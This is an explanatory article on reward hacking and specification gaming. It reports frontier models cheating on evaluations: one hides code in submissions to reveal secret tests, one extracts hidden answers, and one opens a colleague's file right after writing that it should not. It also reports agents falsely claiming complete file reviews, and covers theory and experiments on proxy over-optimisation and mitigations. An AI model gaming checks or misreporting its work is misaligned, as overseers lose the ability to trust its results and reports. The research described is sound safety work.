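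In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

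| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model's real abilities were not far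 ahead of its competitors'.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by a permitted route. All five models tested tried to get round the rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

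### Planted answer keys

A newer benchmark, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers the models of September 2026. It gives a model a hard assignment, makes clear that honest work is expected, and leaves a clue to the answer where the model may find it. In one task, the model must use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The image file contains a pointer to another file that holds the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

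There are ten categories, and the overall score weights them equally. (One of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's views, so the overall score isn't purely a share of attempts.) The table gives the overall score and three of the categories, all in per cent:

| Model | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
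| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39 | 82 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 46 | 92 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 47 | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 70 | 75 | 94 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 72 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 75 | 52 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 75 | 98 | 40 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 78 | 98 | 55 | 15 |

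A model's overall rank is a poor guide to its behavior on any one kind of task. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks but read a competitor's material in every knowledge-work task. Claude Opus 5.5 had by far the lowest overall score, yet it opened or tried to open a planted proof in 62% of the mathematics tasks.

Small changes to the set-up can greatly change how often a model cheats. One such change is to the agent software, which gives a model its tools and passes messages between it and the computer. When Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's own agent software with a general-purpose program, the average cheating rate for Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. For GPT-6 Astra the average hardly changed, but the rate fell from 35% to 5% in creative writing and more than doubled in board games. Adding a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but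 did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to do its own work.

A model may also write out the right rule and then break it. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 came across a log containing the location of a colleague's designs. After seven of its own designs had failed, it wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work because using it would misrepresent its own abilities, but its next command opened the file.

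These percentages don't estimate how often models game their objectives in ordinary use, because the benchmark's designers planted an opportunity to do so in nearly every task. Everyday requests may contain no such opportunities, or kinds that no benchmark includes. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities they planted.

Rates from different benchmarks are hard to combine for similar reasons. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its V3 model by reinforcement learning. V3 had a rate of 0.6% on the same tasks, so the rate was about 23 times as high after the training. In the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, R1, another model trained from V3, gamed the objective only about 1.6 times as often as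 V3 did. Both the trained models and the tasks differ between the two studies, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of loophole in 21 text games and found that a model's exploitation rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another, even when the loopholes were of the same type. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, advises against pooling the results into a single rate. It recommends that researchers report whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they did, and how they decided what counted as an exploit. It also recommends closing the loophole and testing the model again to see whether the behaviour persists.

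## Why a stronger search makes an imperfect objective worse

Closing a loophole and testing again works when the loophole is a single mistake that somebody can find. Most objectives also leave out things people care about, which is harder to notice. A weak search may leave these things unharmed, but a stronger one finds ways to sacrifice them for a higher score.

### What the objective leaves out

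*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this process. In the model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise that objective for as long as it can.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they leave it out of the objective. A version with two attributes and invented numbers shows the effect. Let x be revenue and y be well-being, each measured from an ordinary level of 0, and suppose that resources limit x + y to 4. The designers' utility, meaning how good they consider the result,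 is

10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

Each extra point of either attribute is therefore worth half as much as the point before it. The machine's objective is x alone.

| Revenue (x) | Well-being (y) | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 7.97 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 10 | −6 | −54.00 |

At first the machine helps, because revenue is scarce and well-being is plentiful. The best outcome is an even split between the two. After that, each additional point of revenue is worth less than the well-being lost to gain it, and the losses grow quickly.

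Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if two conditions hold, utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. The first condition is that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility form a compact set.) Diminishing returns like those in the example ensure this. If utility were x + y, the condition would fail, and the machine could trade well-being for revenue forever while utility stayed at 4.

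The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If well-being could not drop below 0, the machine would stop at a utility of 8.94. That is lower than the utility of the best state but higher than the 7.97 it started from, so using the incomplete objective would still have been worthwhile.

The model also assumes that every attribute uses up resources. This excludes cases where one attribute supports another, such as when a contented audience brings in more revenue. Then a search for revenue would tend to protect well-being somewhat, even though the objective doesn't include it.

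### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but safe, in the sense that raising its score never makes the real result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that such proxies hardly exist. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

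where J is the expected return. In other words, a search could move from π to π′, gain score and lose true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two, the rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable. This proxy sometimes scores two options equally when their true values differ, but it never ranks a worse option above a better one.

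This works only if the robot makes no random choices. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The first scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while the second scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The rewards are therefore hackable, because the proxy ranks the first policy higher even though the second has the higher true reward.

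The general proof uses the same idea. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose another policy lies 60% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but 40% of the way on the true reward. A lottery that picks the best policy half the time and the worst policy half the time lies at 50% on both. The proxy ranks the lottery below the policy and the true reward ranks it above, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy lies at the same percentage on both scales, which means the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. An unhackable proxy is therefore either equivalent to the true reward or gives every policy the same score.

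Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds even among only the policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as in the cleaning example without randomness. But a neural network that outputs probabilities can vary them continuously, so its policies don't form a finite list.

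The definition is so strict that a pair counts as hackable even if the only misranked behaviour has a low proxy score and a high true value, which a search for high proxy scores would be unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a system that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability means that a search could go wrong, but gives little indication of how likely this is.

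Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive. They start instead from a reference policy, such as the one before training, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Specification gaming then means that the policy with the best proxy score earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this less strict test. By this standard, the website machine that stops at 8.94 is not gaming its objective, because it still does better than its starting point.

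### Larger networks and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable systems do more harm with a faulty objective. They used four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards that misstated the true reward, and trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest network was between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation. In some cases they also varied the length of training, the precision of the system's actions or the quality of its observations.

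The true reward fell as capability rose with five of the nine proxies. With four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, because the larger networks had learned a different kind of behaviour.

One of the sudden drops occurred where cars join a motorway from a side road. The intended goal was short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their car with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the side road, so nobody on the motorway had to slow down. An example shows why this scores well. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 25 metres a second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30 and the average rises to 27, even though the tenth car never arrives.

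An objective can look sound in a trial with a small network or a short training run, even if a larger network, or the same network trained for longer, would exploit it.

The results depend on what Pan and colleagues chose to call the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because the researchers also counted the political cost of imposing restrictions before people could see the need for them. A reader who cares less about that cost might prefer the larger network's policy, though the motorway result is harder to dispute.

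### The curve of over-optimisation

Capability is hard to put on a scale, since a bigger network and a longer training run are different things. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead measured how far the search had moved the policy from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. If the new policy makes each of its answers eight times as likely as the old one did, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.08. (All logarithms in this part are natural ones.)

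For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking the answers on a scale u from 0 to 1. Picking the best of n multiplies the likelihood of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1), and the distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. The distance is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so it grows very slowly with the number of samples.

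Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for them. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score followed these curves:

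Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly its curve bends back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

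Suppose a best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score peaks at a gain of 1 when the system draws about 147 samples. The gain falls to 0.81 at 10,000 samples and to zero at about 24 million. Someone watching only the proxy score would normally see it rise throughout.

The best-of-n formula is unusually well supported for a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

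A more capable system does not always over-optimise more. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a system's size matters less than how strongly it is optimised, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimisation strength, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same improvement.

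The gold model is also an easier target than a person. The experiment can't detect any gap between people's judgements and what they really want, because it defines the gold model's judgements as correct.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers.

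Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their theoretical model, the true gain from M comparisons at a KL divergence of K can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain too little information to support a higher one. More comparisons raise the ceiling slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

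Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. However, log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the test hardly distinguishes between log M and its square root. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted ready-made answers rather than training a new policy, and they collected no human judgements.

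### When more optimisation does little harm

Over-optimisation doesn't always make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy is the true quality plus random noise, the noise is independent of quality, and both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of an answer is then

average quality + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V_quality/(V_quality + V_noise)

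where V stands for variance, the square of the spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy is on average only 2 above average in truth. The designer gets half the improvement the score promises, but a higher score still means a better answer, however strong the search is.

The gold score in their experiments eventually fell, so something other than this kind of noise must have been involved. They mainly suspect that optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy might have learned from examples in which longer answers were better. A search could then produce answers far longer than any in the examples, well past the point where extra length helped.

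An invented grader shows how rare errors can produce the rise and fall. Most of a model's answers vary in quality around 0 in a bell curve with a spread of 1, and the grader scores them correctly. But one answer in 10,000 is gibberish with a quality of 0, and the grader gives it 100. The average true quality of the best of n is then:

| Samples drawn | Chance of including gibberish | Average true quality of the winner |
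|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

The grader is right 99.99% of the time in every row. The rows differ in how many answers the search looks through, and the more it looks through, the more likely it is to find the one kind that the grader gets wrong.

A proxy can also avoid the decline by properly accounting for uncertainty. In a construction that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof, the proxy score is the expected true quality of an answer given all the comparisons, so answers that the comparisons don't cover get an average score. Under the model's assumptions, a policy's average true quality then equals its average proxy score, so optimising harder may stop improving true quality but can't reduce it. A real reward model doesn't reliably work this way, because a neural network may give a very high score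 to an answer unlike anything in its training data.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove, under certain assumptions, a lower limit on how much a designer must specify for an objective to stay safe however hard a machine optimises it. Their theorem concerns what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes and ignore how the machine reached them. They also devised the three-state example in which a small reward for a means trapped the system.

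Under one definition, an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two levels. The higher level is the value of the outcome when a robot has random, untrained controls. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. The lower level is the value of the outcome when an extremely capable robot pursues a random objective. It would rearrange the world into something that has nothing to do with what people want.

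In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and the threshold is 0.5, so the machine has to reach a safe outcome at least half the time. The threshold lies below the value of random behaviour, so random behaviour must be safe more than half the time. The machine can bring about only one outcome in a million, and the designer has to fix the objective before anyone knows which ones.

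With V for the threshold, s for the share of safe outcomes and a for the share that are attainable, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

(1/a) × [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

For these numbers, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33. Dividing by one in a million gives about 2.33 million bits. (The general theorem has an extra allowance for variation in the results, which lowers the figure for the same case to about 1.08 million.)

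The factor of a million can be explained by an example where the outcomes are in a million separate lists and only one list will be available. The machine will choose the outcome with the highest score on that list. The designer doesn't know which list it will be, so the objective has to carry about 2.33 bits for each of the million lists.

2.33 million bits is about 0.3 megabytes, less than a small photograph can take up, but it is harder to collect from people's choices. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million choices, nearly eight times as many as in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues. The figure depends heavily on what fraction of outcomes is attainable. If it is one in a billion, the designer needs 2.33 billion bits. Requiring safety 99% of the time instead of half the time raises the original figure only to about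 6.5 million. Nobody has measured attainability for a real machine. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The most doubtful assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that one outcome is terrible would give no information about another that differs only in the position of a chair. People's preferences are much more regular than this. For example, the rule that nobody should get hurt excludes an enormous number of outcomes in a few words. If a 1,000-bit rule separated safe outcomes from unsafe ones exactly, 1,000 bits would be enough, however few outcomes were attainable.

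Marklund and colleagues give a partial answer by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a becomes the chance that the machine can reach at least one outcome in a given cell. Suppose each cell has 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, the machine can reach about one cell in a thousand, and the requirement drops from 2.33 million bits to about 2,330. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the chance for the cell is still one in a million, and the requirement doesn't drop.

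Marklund and colleagues argue for the second case on the grounds that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. This is plausible for a cell of nearly identical outcomes, but much less so for a broad category such as "nobody gets hurt", which will usually include something a capable machine could achieve. They call their cells an extreme simplification and leave a fuller treatment to future work. The theorem therefore gives a precise reason to worry about full optimisation if human values are hard to compress into rules, but it doesn't show that they are.

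### Stopping short of the maximum

The same paper offers a more hopeful result, which its authors call Goldilocks' law. Let the machine maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the starting policy)

At λ = 0 the machine keeps its starting policy, which contains no information about the designer's preferences or the environment. As λ rises, the score matters more and staying close to the start matters less. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the machine does better than its starting policy. The only real condition is that the uninformed policies that look equally good beforehand sometimes differ in how well they turn out. But the theorem proves only that such a proxy and setting exist, and it doesn't help a designer find them or guarantee a large improvement.

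Developers of language models often use this kind of penalty. It excludes any good behaviour far from the starting policy, and it may give little protection against extreme scores. For the grader that gives gibberish 100 points, no value of λ raises the average true quality by more than about 0.06. Any λ large enough to favour good answers noticeably also makes the model produce mostly gibberish. Best-of-1,000 sampling achieves 2.9 with the same grader because it uses only the order of the scores. Capping the scores would make the penalty work better in this case.

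In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect resembled that of early stopping, or ending training before the search has gone too far. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping gives up any gains from further training, and the designer has to know when to stop. The proxy score can't be used to decide this, because it keeps rising after true performance peaks. People can check samples of behaviour during training, but a sudden drop of the kind Pan and colleagues found may leave little time to react. As a rule of thumb, the formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons allows only about 0.69 more divergence.

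Designers can also collect new judgements during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Collecting new judgements also takes more human labour.

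A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation in another way. It ranks the starting policy's actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely each action was at the start. With q = 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as before, so the gibberish, which began at one in 10,000, can rise to at most one in 100, and the average true quality is about 2.6. The same limit applies to excellent actions that the starting policy almost never takes, so a quantilizer based on human Go players would seldom have played AlphaGo's move 37. The method also requires a starting policy whose worst behaviour would be tolerable even if it became 100 times as likely.

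*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever the system's estimates disagree with each other or its human judges do. This protects against errors only if they cause disagreement.

In the website model, limiting what the machine may change could help. If it has to keep well-being constant, it can raise revenue only by using spare resources, so every gain is real. But the machine has to protect attributes that its designers never listed, and it can't make worthwhile trades, such as the early ones that raised utility from 7.97 to 9.50.

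Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep those trades by letting people change the objective as the world changes. Revenue matters most to the designers at the start, so they tell the machine to raise it. At x = 2 and y = 2, the two attributes matter equally, and the designers turn the machine off. The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes no resources and works slowly enough for people to react. The designers must also be able to tell when well-being has become more important than revenue, even though they left well-being out of the objective because it was so hard to measure.

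## A worked case: telling a machine to keep a journal

"Keep a journal" is ambiguous, though it sounds easier to score than well-being. A journal may be a diary, a log of work done or, in health care, a patient's record. Keeping one may mean writing it, continuing it or preserving what is already in it, and each meaning needs a different objective. For example, a machine that gets a point for every new entry could overwrite last year's pages without losing any points.

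Suppose a woman asks an assistant program on her phone to keep her diary. The program can read her messages, location and calendar. One day 20 things happen to her, and three matter. Her brother rings to say he is getting married, she argues with a colleague and regrets it, and she feels dizzy on the stairs. The other 17 are things like bus rides, meetings and cups of coffee. This diary and its scores are invented, and the behaviour described at each stage is whatever would score best, though a real search might not find it. The experiments on summaries, clinical notes and work reports are real.

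### Entries, pages and words

The simplest objective gives one point per entry, so a thousand one-word entries earn 1,000 points, while a thoughtful page earns 1. The designer can instead count at most one entry a day, assuming that each entry has something in it, but a blank page with a date at the top still earns the point. A minimum length of 200 words rules out the blank page. The designer is now assuming that words carry information, but repeating "It was a day like any other" 29 times meets the minimum with 203 words. The text needn't be true either. In the data-entry test of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models passed a loose check of the answer's format by inventing a summary of a missing article.

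Padding can also raise a score that counts matches rather than words. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name people's emotions in its own words. The scoring rule ignored surplus synonyms, so an extra word didn't lower the score and might match the right answer. The paper reports that the model produced long lists of emotion words that were harder to read, and the researchers added a penalty for length. A maximum length would also shorten the diary, but it wouldn't help the machine choose what to include.

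### True and beside the point

The next repair is to score the share of statements that are true. This works only if somebody can check them, and it leaves the choice of statements to the machine. An entry containing only "The sun rose" scores 100%. If the minimum length still applies, the machine can meet it by adding that the sun set and that the week has seven days.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, faced a real version of this problem when they trained a language model to give long answers to factual questions. Their scoring program split each answer into claims and checked each claim against web search results. The basic reward was F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims and F is the number supported by the search results. A single supported claim earns 0.5 and 20 earn 0.95, so the model had some incentive to say more. In other runs they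 added a reward for the number of supported claims, or a reward for relevance, which another model judged by comparing the answer with one from the original model.

| What the reward counted | Claims that were true | True claims per answer | How often a judge preferred the answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| Truth | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
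| Truth and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Truth and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for truth and detail produced the most accurate answers in the table, but also the least useful. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled them with correct general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then recited facts about immigration law.

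Judging relevance largely solved the problem in this experiment, although the judge in the last column was a language model (GPT-4o) and no people checked the results. The method is harder to apply to a diary because a diary entry doesn't answer a question. The designer would first have to decide what the entry should be relevant to.

### Twenty events

A designer who wants the entry to be about the day can score it by the share of the day's events it covers. This requires a list of those events, and writing that list is already a way of keeping a journal. If the assistant writes the list, it can include only one event, mention that event in the entry and score 100%. Whoever writes the list must also decide what counts as one event. If a bus ride is split into waiting, boarding, sitting and getting off, it counts four times as much as the brother's call.

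Suppose somebody else supplies a fair list of 20 events, and the page has room for ten. Every choice of ten covers 50% of the list, so they all score the same. A machine that chose at random would include all three important events on about one day in ten, and leave out all three just as often.

The designer could avoid the list by having people write some example entries and scoring the machine's text by how closely it resembles them. Researchers working on automatic summarization did this for years with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases two texts share. One of these, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

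*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus et al., 2017) trained a model to summarise news articles, using ROUGE-L as the reward. The model's ROUGE-L score rose from 35.5 to 39.1. Five people then rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10, and average readability was down from 6.76 before this training to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. One summary of a motor-racing report included the passage "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." That summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, a related measure, while a more readable summary of the same article by the earlier model scored 41.6. When the researchers tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, almost every summary ran to the maximum length and many stopped in mid-sentence.

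To fix this, they combined the ROUGE reward with the original training, in which the model learned to predict the next word of summaries written by people. This raised readability to 7.04 and relevance to 7.45, with a ROUGE-L score of 36.9. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) later suggested that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test of success had probably amplified its faults, and reported more relevant summaries using a learned measure.

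### Notes written for doctors

Clinical notes are a more favourable case than a diary, because a recording or transcript of the consultation holds everything that was said. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, had GPT-4o extract a list of claims from each conversation between a doctor and a patient. They then trained a smaller model to write the notes, and scored each note on two measures. Recall, R, is the share of the listed claims that the note covers. Precision, P, is the share of the note's own claims that the conversation supports. The reward was

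10 × 2PR/(P + R)

which is high only if both are high. Training raised recall from 64.6% to 69.2% and precision from 84.4% to 89.9%. A language model also compared notes from before and after training, and preferred the later ones for completeness and brevity. Jhaveri and colleagues report no evaluation by clinicians.

A machine might stuff a note with every plausible medical term to raise such a score. Olev and Alumäe (2026), in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, looked for this after training models on a similar score, which compares the medical concepts in a note with those in a reference note, and didn't find it. The notes stayed at about 295 words, much like those of competing systems, and a judge model classed only 0.08% of the claims in their larger system's notes as having no basis in the conversation. Olev and Alumäe credit the precision half of the score. For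 example, if the reference contains 20 concepts, a list of 100 guesses that includes 18 of them has a recall of 0.9 but a precision of 0.18, for a combined score of 0.30. A note without padding that mentions 18 concepts and gets 11 right scores 0.58. The evidence comes mainly from synthetic conversations, and language models both wrote the reference notes and judged the results.

The most direct comparison of rewards is in *ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026), which used different rewards to train the same small model to write notes on Thai consultations. Before training, the model's notes covered 38.4% of the facts on a reference list. Training on ROUGE-L raised the ROUGE-L score from 0.318 to 0.349 but cut coverage to 33.9%. Training on completeness and accuracy instead raised coverage to 61.4%, but the ROUGE-L score fell to 0.229 and accuracy fell by about one percentage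 point. Coverage changed similarly on 44 consultations from another clinic, falling from 42.5% to 35.7% with the first reward and rising to 63.7% with the second.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the second reward worked, because the researchers measured success with the same scores they had used for training. Another language model had written the reference list, and the researchers validated the scores against one physician's judgement.

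### What each event is worth

Jhaveri and colleagues' formula counts every claim equally. Applied to the diary, it would give 2.6 out of 10 to an entry with only the three important events and 9.2 to an entry with only the other 17. The designer can correct this by giving 10 points for each important event and 1 for each of the others. A full list of the day's events would still score highest, so the designer also subtracts 2 points for every event mentioned.

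| Entry (all statements true) | Equal claims, out of 10 | 10 points or 1 point per event | The same, less 2 per event mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 2.6 | 30 | 24 |
| The other 17 | 9.2 | 17 | −17 |
| All 20 | 10 | 47 | 7 |

The entry that the woman would want finally scores highest in the last column. But this scoring assumes that somebody knows which events matter before the machine writes the entry. If the designer's rule wrongly treats phone calls as trivial, including the brother's call earns 1 point and loses 2, so the best entry leaves it out. Some events also become important only later; a dizzy spell, for example, may mean nothing until there have been three in a month.

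Physicians helped Kalavantavanich and colleagues design a real scale of this kind. Its six levels run from facts that affect the diagnosis, through facts that affect treatment and facts that every record must contain, down to "irrelevant". The physicians could agree on the levels because a clinical note has a known use. The "irrelevant" level covers vague complaints and very specific context, which might be the best part of a diary.

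The model earned a separate reward for labelling each fact with the right level, so the levels did not act as weights as the diary's points do. This reward, together with those for extracting the facts and following the format, had little effect on how many of the important facts reached the note. The share from the top three levels rose from 71.0% to 71.2% in one test set and from 71.8% to 72.1% in the other.

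Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that users could reweight the claims to suit their preferences, such as brevity or complete billing. The best note for billing may not be the best for the next doctor, and the designer has to choose between them.

The woman could instead rate each entry out of ten at bedtime, so nobody would have to write weights. Her ratings would reward prose she enjoys reading that evening. An entry that says the colleague started the argument might please her more than an accurate one. This fix assumes that in ten years she will want from the diary what she likes tonight. It also assumes that she will notice what is missing. She may, since she was there, but a doctor reading a note about someone else's consultation may not.

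### From six to-dos to fourteen

AI agents that write software already keep journals of a sort. They work for long periods without supervision and then report what they did, and people and later agents rely on the reports. Here the list of events exists, because the software running the agent records every command it runs and every file it opens, so researchers can compare the report with that list.

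*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files. All the files would fit into each model's working memory at once, and a file counted as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. In its report, the agent admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

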